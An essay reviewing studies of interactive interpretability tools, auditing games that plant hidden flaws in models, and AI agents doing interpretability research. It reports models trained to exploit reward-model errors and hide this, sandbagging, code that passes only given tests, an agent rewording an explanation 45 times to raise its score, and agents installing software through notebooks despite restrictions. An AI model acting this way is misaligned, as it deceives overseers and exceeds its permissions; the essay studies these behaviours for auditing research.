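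Participants answered multiple-choice questions about real problems with AI, such as a recruiting tool that ranked women lower, both before and afterwards. After adjustment for earlier scores, people who read the PDF scored about 1 percentage point lower than people who used the interactive tutorial, and people without a tutorial scored about 4 points lower than the interactive group. Neither difference was significant. The standard error was 3 points, so the interactive tutorial could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points better than the PDF to 5 points worse.

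Zhao and colleagues still conclude that interactive simulations work well, partly because the interactive groups improved significantly on three of the four topics. But one group's improvement can be significant and another's not, even when their gains are similar. On diversity, the interactive group's average rose significantly, from 0.69 to 0.81. The average for the group without a tutorial rose from 0.63 to 0.71, which narrowly missed significance.

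Scores on language models fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models are less intuitive than the other topics, but the later questions may have been harder, since scores also fell among people who had no tutorial. Participants still rated their own AI literacy higher than before, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale after the interactive tutorial and 0.15 after the PDF.

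Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit from *Transformer Explainer*, a web page that runs GPT-2 in the user's browser. The user types a sentence, follows an animated diagram of the model's calculations, and moves a slider that makes the choice of the next word more or less random. Ninety people who knew little about generative AI spent up to 45 minutes with either this page, a popular blog post or a popular video series. On a seven-question quiz afterwards, *Transformer Explainer* users answered 73.3 percent correctly, significantly more than either other group.

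The significance tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the page. Two-sided tests would double the p-values from 0.021 to about 0.042, so the quiz result would still pass the usual threshold. The exclusions are a bigger concern. Cho and colleagues dropped 38 of the 128 participants, some for spending too little time and others for failing simple questions about the material they had studied. Those questions differed between the groups, so if one set was harder, the people who remained in that group may have been more attentive than those in the others.

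The page also differs from a blog post in ways other than interactivity. Users gave their highest ratings to its guided tour, which explains the model step by step, and rated the option to type their own text lower. However, they did comparatively badly on the only part of the model that had no interactive elements of its own. This is some evidence that interaction helped, although that part may also have been harder to understand.

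People who watched the videos thought they understood about as much as users of the page did, but they scored lower. Passive material can therefore also give a false sense of understanding.

The two studies may have reached different results because they tested different things. Cho and colleagues asked about the mechanisms that people had just manipulated on the page, while Zhao and colleagues asked people to apply what they had learned to real cases. An interpretability researcher also wants to understand the mechanism in front of her, so the more favorable result, from Cho and colleagues, is more relevant. But unlike people taking a lesson, she has no teacher who already knows the answer and can lead her to it.

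### More experiments without higher scores

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues compared Transformer Explainer with a tool for intervening inside a model. PatchLens shows each prompt as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word closest to the model's state at that point, according to the logit lens. Users patch an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's, and a third grid shows the result.

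The researchers randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI, 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Participants' own prompts per person, including extended examples | 6.6 | 0.9 |

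PatchLens users answered an average of 1.22 fewer questions correctly than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. This result doesn't settle which tool people learned more from, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 questions or more. One question relied on the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group also began the study more interested in learning about AI.

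PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher despite their lower scores, but the difference in ratings was well within the margin of error. The differences in mental demand and in the number of people who wrote their own prompts were clearer.

The experiment compares two kinds of interaction and measures learning, not discovery. PatchLens users tried about seven times as many of their own prompts, which would matter a great deal in research, but the quiz covered general facts about language models rather than anything users had found with those prompts. The extra prompts may also be due more to the tutorial than to patching. Each tutorial unit suggested that participants try their own prompt, and many reused the tutorial's questions with new content. For example, one unit tested whether the model could know a favorite color mentioned in an earlier conversation, and a participant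 asked the same about a favorite pet.

Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop that was closer to research. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a notebook to explore their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behavior. One student gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress", followed by "pilot". The word "steward" ranked highly in several middle-layer cells, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

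The same student wasn't sure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". Another generated more variations of a prompt than they could read. These beginners quickly made observations but had trouble designing a broader experiment to test them. Researchers can run such an experiment as a batch analysis, but they still have to design it.

A display may also please people without changing what they do. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Forty-two of them saw a chart that predicted how empathetic, sycophantic or toxic the chatbot would be. The software calculated a direction for each trait from differences in average activations, much as the font tool calculated its bolding vector. It then measured how far the activations at the end of a user's instructions pointed in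 that direction.

People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they wrote about as many versions of their instructions as the group without it, averaging 1.64 compared with 1.58. The two groups' final chatbots had similar predicted traits, and people who saw the chart were no more confident that they could foresee unintended behavior. The chart had little chance to help, since the task was fairly easy and most people revised their instructions at most once.

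Karny and colleagues also report that the chart increased trust in the chatbot. Trust averaged 5.60 out of 7 with the chart and 5.13 without it. This was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of the groups' answers, so it could easily be a false positive. The group with the chart had also been slightly more trusting before seeing it, and trust changed by a similar amount in both groups.

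People's predictions differed significantly from the chart's on eleven of fifteen traits. But people made these predictions before they saw the chart, so the comparison can't show whether the chart improved their judgment. The comparison also relies on the software's scores being correct. In the researchers' own tests, those scores tracked some traits much better than others, and the score for making things up was the least reliable.

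### Practitioners with and without steering

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied people doing work much closer to interpretability research. Eight machine learning researchers and engineers looked for faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with words. One was that writing in a photo could override what the photo showed. The other was a gender bias, in which replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's prediction toward a lower-status job.

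For each fault, participants first used a table of SAE features ranked by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Once they had begun to form hypotheses, or had stopped making progress, the researchers turned on a steering slider. It ran from −1, which switched a feature off, to 1, which doubled it:

new activation = old activation × (1 + slider position)

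The attribution score multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the model's score for a label changes with that activation. For small movements of the slider, therefore,

change in the model's score ≈ slider position × attribution

If the approximation were exact, the table would already contain everything steering could reveal about a single feature. The slider adds information where the approximation fails, which may often happen when someone switches a strong feature off completely.

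| | Writing in the photo | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction by steering | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The perfect success rate has no baseline for comparison, because participants couldn't correct a prediction until they got the slider. They always worked without steering first, so practice could explain some of the changes in how they reasoned. Practice may also explain why they needed fewer attempts on the gender bias task, which always came second.

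Labarta and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that a study can't show whether one tool works better than another when everyone succeeds. Both faults were easy to guess because the writing and the person's gender were plainly visible in the pictures. One participant wanted a problem that people couldn't figure out on their own, because it was unclear whether steering would help with anything less obvious.

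One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt without having recognized it or identified the responsible feature. Being able to make progress without a hypothesis is an advantage of quick trials, but it also means that someone can correct a prediction without understanding what was wrong with it. Another participant, who hadn't identified the feature that responded to writing, strengthened features for bananas and cities until the model answered "Banana" and "Berlin". Strengthening the features for the right answer enough may produce that answer regardless of what caused the wrong one.

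Most participants instead switched off a suspicious feature and checked whether the right answer returned. This is a better test of whether the feature caused the error, although the feature might also affect the prediction in other ways. Three participants warned that a correction to one image might not work on others. A script could switch off each of the 50 highest-ranked features in turn on a thousand photos with writing in them, and report how often this corrected a wrong prediction and how often it spoiled a correct one.

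Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did. Several others thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it retrained the model. People can evidently get the result they want from a steering tool while misunderstanding what it does.

### Trust based on the model's response

Before they could steer the model, two of the eight participants in Labarta and colleagues' study expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. After steering, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes, which is better evidence than plausibility. Five participants pointed out limits to their conclusions without being asked. One questioned whether the features were independent of each other.

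But a tool's response can also mislead users. In the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people did little better than chance when they had tried to change a wrong prediction and failed. Labarta and colleagues chose faults that steering could correct, so their participants never had to interpret a slider that had no effect.

Concern about misplaced trust is older than these tools. A 2020 study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that data scientists often "misuse" interpretability tools and trust the results too much, according to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). *PatchLens* adds that they apply the results beyond what the methods support. Technical experience evidently doesn't prevent these mistakes.

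A researcher who has watched her own change take effect may be more careful than one who has only read a chart, or she may be more easily convinced by a single example. Labarta and colleagues included no false explanations, so they couldn't tell appropriate trust from excessive trust.

### Ratings without a comparison

Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had measured what steering does for users. In one, by Diallo and others, 190 people rated the emotions in text written by a steered model. They noticed most of the intended emotions, and the text became less coherent when the steering was too strong. This shows that readers can perceive the effect of steering, but the participants weren't using steering to investigate a model.

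The other study, *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), introduces an interface for finding features that match a concept. The user types a concept, sees which layers have the most relevant features, explores a map of them, and tests a feature by entering text or steering the model. Twelve computer science students who had taken part in language model research used the interface for 40 minutes after 20 minutes of training. They first looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then chose a concept of their own and tried to find and validate at least one feature for it.

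Li and colleagues asked twelve students to rate ten statements about ConceptViz, and the averages ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. They don't report how many students found a suitable feature, how long it took, or how ConceptViz compared with any other tool. Neuronpedia would have been an obvious comparison, since ConceptViz uses its feature labels. The ratings also don't show which parts of the interface were most useful, because the highest- and lowest-rated of the six views differed by only 0.16 points, or two rating points in total across the twelve students.

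Many of the students said that they had discovered unexpected things about features. Nobody checked whether these were true.

ConceptViz plots how strongly a feature responds to each text against how closely that text matches the feature's label. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user examining a feature labeled as referring to plants noticed a text with a strong response but a poor match. The text used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responded partly to the word itself. Someone who read only a list of typical examples could easily have missed this. A script could also list the texts with the largest mismatches, but a person would still have to read them to work out what was wrong.

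Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested their own tool, SAEfarer, with five doctoral students whose research related to interpretability. The students spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Its SAE had 6,144 features, and looking at each one for ten seconds would take 17 hours. SAEfarer ranks the features by how they relate to the model's predictions and mistakes. For example, it can list the features most associated with science articles the model mistook for business news.

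The software searches through all the features and the researcher examines the most promising ones, which is a good division of labor. But a script could also calculate the ranking and print it as a table. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the students gained anything from exploring the results interactively.

The students found problems the developers could fix. SAEfarer showed only a few words around each place where a feature was active. When a feature seemed to cause mistakes, the students sometimes couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. If they copied the visible words into the tool's test box, the feature could respond differently, because the missing words had also affected it. Some features had no clear meaning. One student said the SAE's quality would limit what the tool could do.

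The five students gave SAEfarer an average usability score of 79 out of 100, considered "good". In the PatchLens experiment, both PatchLens and Transformer Explainer scored below 68, the usual benchmark for acceptable usability, even though Transformer Explainer had received better ratings than a blog post and videos in its developers' own study. These scores are weak evidence about which tool is better because the studies were so different. Kerrigan and colleagues met each SAEfarer participant on a video call, while the PatchLens participants were strangers recruited online who had no background in AI.

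### No timed comparison with researchers

A brief search found no study that timed interpretability researchers with and without a live interface. The published studies give some reason to think that interactive material can help beginners learn how a model works, and they show that practitioners given a slider will use it to test their guesses. They do not estimate how much time the slider saves or how many of the resulting conclusions are true.

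Some of these studies could have produced such an estimate with modest changes. Li and colleagues asked all the students to look for the same feature, so they could have timed the search and had half the students use a script that ranked features by similarity to "negative emotions". They would still have needed an independent test of whether each student had chosen the right feature.

They would also have needed many more people. If students' times varied as much as in the earlier live-programming calculation, a comparison of two groups of six could reliably detect only a difference of about 134 percent or more (0.82 × √(16/6) ≈ 1.34). Even if each student used both methods on different concepts, a study with a dozen participants would probably miss a 20 percent time saving, which would be useful in a long research project.

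## Tests in which investigators search for a planted flaw

Nobody checked whether the discoveries that students reported making with ConceptViz were correct. In a known-answer test, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers can then mark each answer right or wrong and time how long it took. This comes much closer to measuring true findings per hour than ratings or counts of insights do. The usual weakness of these tests is that they don't penalize false findings, so an investigator who reports the planted flaw along with nine imaginary ones often gets full marks.

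### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, an early test of this kind, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a learned link between a trigger and a wrong answer. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a photo made the classifier answer "bullfrog" 96 percent of the time. Other triggers were a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, or an ordinary object already in the photo, such as a fork.

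Nine methods then generated images meant to reveal each trigger. One closely resembled the program that automated the search for pasted objects after the baseball discovery. A thousand people took part, with 100 assigned to each method and another 100 shown the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. If people who didn't recognize a trigger guessed at random, a score of 50 percent would mean that about 43 percent had recognized it ((0.5 − 0.125)/0.875 ≈ 0.43). None of the methods worked for the style triggers. Images based on neurons inside the classifier were less helpful than images based directly on its wrong answer, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the inner neurons added distracting features. Such features could also sidetrack someone browsing feature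 pages one at a time.

Participants read the output of a batch analysis and couldn't ask for another image. Their task was also easier than a real investigator's, because they were given a list of eight options and knew which wrong answer to look for. Later tests let investigators choose their own steps.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known of these tests is an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw in a language model and other groups search for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a flaw involving reward models, which developers often use in training to imitate human ratings of a model's answers. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of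 the errors and to hide this when questioned. It also began exploiting the other five, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 was invented. The times below are how long a team took to discover what the model had learned about reward models.

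| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, SAEs | an SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, training data, SAEs | odd behavior, then SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | weights, training data, no SAEs | odd answers, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | conversation with the model only | not found | more than 14 | more than 70 |

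One researcher got the fastest result by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features it activated. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was active on the invented documents.

Teams 1 and 2 were originally a single team. A researcher in New York found the documents before most of the team in California had woken up, so the organizers moved everyone who hadn't seen the solution to a separate team. Without that researcher, the group with SAEs would have taken 11 hours, compared with 6 hours for the team without SAEs. Teams 1 and 2 had the same tools, but one used about 20 times as many researcher-hours as the other. As in the time-sharing trials, differences between people could easily hide the effect of a tool.

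Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The researchers began the answer with a fake private note and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an "Oxford study", which would have led directly to the documents. But the team had found the documents slightly earlier by searching for an invented person's name that kept recurring, a shortcut that probably wouldn't be available with real training data.

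Team 4's failure shows that the problem wasn't trivial, but the team lacked both the training data and the SAEs. The teams also differed in size and background, and all four could choose each step after seeing the last result. The game therefore can't separate the effect of interactivity from the effects of access, method and skill. The published accounts of the teams' successes also leave out most dead ends, although two teams spent time on the model's irrelevant belief that the year was 2025.

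### SAE search compared with text search

After the game, Marks and colleagues tried a much simpler search for the documents, using a small separate language model to rank the training data by similarity in meaning to the sentence that had worked for Team 1. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search didn't use the audited model, so Team 1's feature may have been mainly a convenient way to find text about AI behavior.

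SAEs did work in some cases where the text search usually failed. Starting from a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, the researchers could use an SAE to find the invented documents, even though recipes and documents about reward models share little text. They also listed the 83 features that were almost always active at the marker that opens the model's turn, and two of these concerned errors in reward models. A script can produce such a list, and a person can read it in a few minutes.

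A script could have shortened Team 1's search too. The researcher had checked the features active at the full stop, which turned out to be a poor position. With an SAE trained later, a similar feature ranked 6th at a better position in the same sentence, and 37th when the researchers summed activity over the whole sentence. Choosing the sentence took human judgment, but going through the features one by one may have been unnecessary.

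Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle help with audits, but that they would need more blinded games to be confident. Such games are hard to repeat, because investigators who know the answer can't play again. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game with ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. They had only one team of investigators and say they couldn't estimate detection rates. They explored SAEs only after the game, when everyone knew the answers.

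### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

An AI agent can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like, because each run starts with no memory of the last. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such an agent to investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained four models for each behavior, planting it with either example conversations or invented documents and concealing it with either weaker or stronger training.

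In all 13 configurations, the agent, a small Claude model, could chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of them it had an extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times in each configuration. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, continuing plain text, or writing the user's messages, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
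| Prefilling, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the bulk versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent received all the answers at once. These tools worked from outside the model, without access to its activations.

Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On these models, the five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With 16 runs on each of 14 models, the margin of error on that gain is about 7 points if the runs are treated as independent. The tools made almost no difference on models that were trained on conversations and given the same concealment training. They lowered the success rate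 by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models given the stronger concealment training. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

They did help with particular behaviors. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs when it chatted with the model. It succeeded in 8 runs when given a list of SAE features about governance and regulation, but in 15 with each of two of the bulk prompting tools. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to tune their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the tools work.

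The success rates look better than they would in real research because investigators were allowed ten guesses and had no reason to hold back doubtful ones. If each successful run contained one correct guess, only about 6 percent of the guesses made with even the best tool identified the planted quirk (0.58/10). The other guesses weren't necessarily false, since the models may have had real quirks that nobody planted.

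### When good evidence doesn't lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested what evidence each tool produced without an agent operating it. Some tools that produced good evidence didn't help the agent succeed. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

Agents often didn't use the tool enough. When the agent could ask the model to continue plain text one prompt at a time, it never did so in two-thirds of runs. For behaviors that the bulk version reliably revealed, the agent found them in only about 15 percent of runs. In a summary of an earlier version of the results, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that agents often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation.

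Tools could also distract the agent. One tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without an extra tool, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Another tool steered the model toward honesty, but steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed up the false confessions. On the easiest models, the Petri summaries lowered success by 5 points, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

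Agents could see the right evidence and still misinterpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

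People may have the same difficulties. Labarta's participants, for example, corrected a prediction without understanding the slider. However, these percentages are for one small AI model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. The lesson for designers of feature pages is that a page has to make the next test easy to run, as well as display a relevant feature.

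### How much of this was live

None of these tests compared live and batch use of the same method. In AuditBench, the SAE tool accepted no input and returned a filtered list of features that a script had calculated from 50 fixed prompts. Unlike the researcher on Team 1, the agent couldn't enter its own sentence and see which features responded. The poor result for SAEs therefore applies to a batch report and is weak evidence about a live feature browser. The steering tools did accept new prompts, but the agent couldn't adjust the steering strength.

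The agent succeeded about 35 percent of the time with prompting tools that ran one trial at a time, and 52 to 58 percent of the time with versions that ran many. The comparison is rough, because in the bulk versions a second model also wrote the prompts and the agent had far more answers to read. Still, the most successful tools combined the two ways of working, letting the agent suggest a direction, run a batch, read the results and choose again.

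Batches help because a clue may appear in only a small share of answers. In the auditing game, with one of Team 3's fake private notes, 11 percent of the model's answers mentioned reward models or the training process that uses them. Someone who read five answers would have had a 56 percent chance of seeing no such mention (0.89⁵ ≈ 0.56). With 50 answers, the chance falls to 0.3 percent.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave the investigator no control over what it saw. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off. An AI investigator saw the same ten random examples in every condition, with or without the output of one interpretability method, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods that measure how sensitive a decision is to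 each piece of input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The investigator could not choose a new example after seeing a result, so the test measures only how much the information in each method's output helped. A live tool might have helped more by letting the investigator test a guess.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) comes nearest to comparing free exploration with a script. Liu and Yang trained models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of a risk factor. An AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, chose its own calculations and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for, and the auditor did not have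 that list. Free exploration can find a flaw without such a list, an advantage that browsing also had over a script in the baseball case.

Unusually, Liu and Yang also counted false reports. Of the auditor's 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed a predefined test. Most of these described real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15 percent of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. The auditor almost always found the planted flaw, so a study that recorded only that result would have missed the false reports.

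### Planted and natural flaws

Critics object that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or so strange that finding them tests the wrong skill. Several researchers who plant such flaws share this concern. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. In the auditing game, the invented documents stated the hidden objective outright. The model had absorbed so much of this material that it mentioned the reward-model errors in 12 of 500 texts it wrote from an empty prompt.

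The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which looked for odd behavior that nobody had planted and found its causes by editing the prompt. For example, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An AI investigator then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behavior. SAEs and two tools that describe activations in words didn't improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped find planted behaviors.

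Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted behavior often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, so an investigator can find it by looking for active concepts that nobody has mentioned. In natural cases, the cause is usually something already in the prompt, such as the name "max". The tools typically detected the cause and the behavior, but hardly ever the link between them. Steering and patching might have revealed that link, but the researchers excluded them because they could have let an investigator approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their negative result therefore doesn't apply to a live steering page.

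The way researchers plant a behavior also affects how easily interpretability tools detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the tools detected a quirk much more easily with some training methods than with others, and the most realistic method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret.

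Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the game's model with different concealment training. Two prompting techniques that had exposed the original model's flaw almost never worked on the new one. An SAE that hadn't been trained on the invented documents still contained a feature that was active when the model exploited the errors. Nobody ran a game with this model, so we don't know whether a team would have noticed that feature among the others.

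Zhong and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that failures are informative even if the test is artificial, because a method that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is a good answer if planted flaws are just easier to find than real ones, but a weaker one if they are strange, because a method could miss an unusual rule and still explain ordinary behavior. The argument also doesn't help to interpret successes, which Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest often don't carry over beyond the test.

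Another defense of interpretability tools is that they are useful for suggesting ideas, even if they can't show which idea is right. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases, including planned rhymes, in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behavior. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are very few, and Claude Opus may have already read about planned rhymes, but the result is a reason to ask whether researchers need a tool to come up with such ideas.

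In a comparison of live and batch work, how natural the flaw is could favor one group, even though both would look for the same flaw. A planted concept that stands out in a list of features suits a batch report, while a mistake that depends on the name of one input may suit someone who can edit the prompt and immediately see the effect. Karvonen and colleagues' program investigates a natural behavior of that second kind for about one to two dollars and measures what each edit does, so researchers can grade an investigator's predictions without planting a flaw.

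## AI agents as users of interpretability tools

The AI investigator in AuditBench chatted with a model and read the output of prepared tools. Other agents now write and run their own interpretability experiments. Each of these agents reads one result before choosing the next step, as a person does with an interactive tool. This is true even when a laboratory runs a hundred of them overnight and reads their reports in the morning, as it might with a batch analysis.

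AI agents don't get bored, and a fun interface doesn't keep them working longer. They type commands instead of dragging sliders, and they mostly read text. If interactive tools help them, the benefit must come mainly from shorter waits or from choosing each step freely. Experiments with agents can therefore isolate properties that an interface with sliders combines.

### A notebook that stays open

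The case for letting agents run code interactively comes mainly from *You and Your Research Agent*, in which the interpretability research company Goodfire reports that agents are far more effective at experiments when they can use a live notebook. Most agents at the time could only write scripts and run them from the beginning.

In a notebook, the agent loads the model once and it stays in memory, so when a cell fails, the agent can correct and rerun that cell without reloading the model. Suppose loading takes three minutes, the experiment takes ten seconds, and the agent needs ten attempts to get the code right. With a script that reloads the model each time, the attempts take 10 × 190 = 1,900 seconds, or about 32 minutes. In a notebook, they take 180 + 10 × 10 = 280 seconds, or less than five minutes. The notebook saves time only by shortening the waits, and a script that sent its requests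 to a model already running on a server would save nearly as much.

Goodfire also found that agents working with scripts left behind many near-duplicate files, whereas a notebook kept each experiment's code, results and notes together. That makes the work easier to review, although agents can create the same hidden state that makes people's notebooks hard to re-run. Notebooks also posed a security problem, because some agents that weren't allowed to install software in the usual way realized they could do it through the notebook.

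This is the experience of one company, Goodfire, without a controlled comparison, and Goodfire built the notebook tool it recommends. The models it names, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are no longer the latest.

### Several rounds or a single pass

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested more directly whether it helps an agent to choose each step. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component does in circuits from six published studies. A circuit is a group of model components that together perform a task. In one version, Claude worked as an agent that proposed hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, read the results and chose again, averaging 4.5 rounds per component. In the other, it received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass.

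The agent matched the published explanations about as often as the single pass did. One possible reason is that the model had already memorized some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues prompted it about one well-known circuit, it listed the components and their roles from memory. But both the agent and the single pass did much worse when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results for that circuit, so neither relied on memory alone.

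The published explanations may also be wrong. One component supposedly focuses on the previous token, but it focused on that token more than any other in only 42 percent of 150 new examples. Haklay and colleagues therefore added a measure that doesn't rely on published explanations and instead checks whether components that a system has grouped together can replace one another without much effect on the model's output. On this measure, the agent had a higher average than the single pass on two of five tasks and a lower one on the other three.

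Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of SAE features from Delphi, their own AI agent and human experts. Delphi, a widely used program, has a language model label each feature from texts that activate it. The agent could also test its own sentences, steer the model and revise its explanation. The experts used Neuronpedia, where they could try prompts and steer the feature. On 27 features, Delphi scored 83.8 percent, the agent 81.6 percent and the experts 67.6 percent.

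The scoring probably favored simple explanations, which makes this result weaker evidence against people using live tools. A language model had to use each explanation to predict which texts or words would activate the feature. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on recognizing the right sentences, while an expert's explanation that also mentioned "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne applied their own criteria, which included covering edge cases and effects on the output, and judged the experts' explanations to be better.

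The agent could see its score as it worked, and in one run it reworded an explanation 45 times to gain about 2 percentage points without investigating the feature any further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. If quick feedback comes from a poor measure, repeated revision can raise the agent's score without improving its explanations.

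*SAGE* (2025) suggests the opposite. It reports that an agent that tests and refines several explanations of a feature at once produces explanations that predict the feature's activity better than those from existing methods. Keeping several explanations may have helped as much as working in rounds. In all three studies, the task was to explain a preselected component or feature. Researchers know roughly which results to collect for such a task, so an agent gains less from choosing them itself than it might in a more open search.

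### Searching 131,072 features

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, from September 2026, an agent receives a concept, such as job postings or Portuguese, and must find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent can write up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activate, or measure how strongly they activate particular features. It can repeat this any number of times within an hour before submitting one feature.

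The benchmark compares that feature with one chosen by experts. The rank score is 100 if the two are equally prominent among the features active on relevant texts. The activation score is 100 if the feature perfectly separates relevant texts from others. The steering score measures how much more of the concept appears when the feature is strengthened than with no steering or with steering in a random direction. The overall score is the average of the three. Each agent attempted each of the 20 tasks three times.

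| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
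| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
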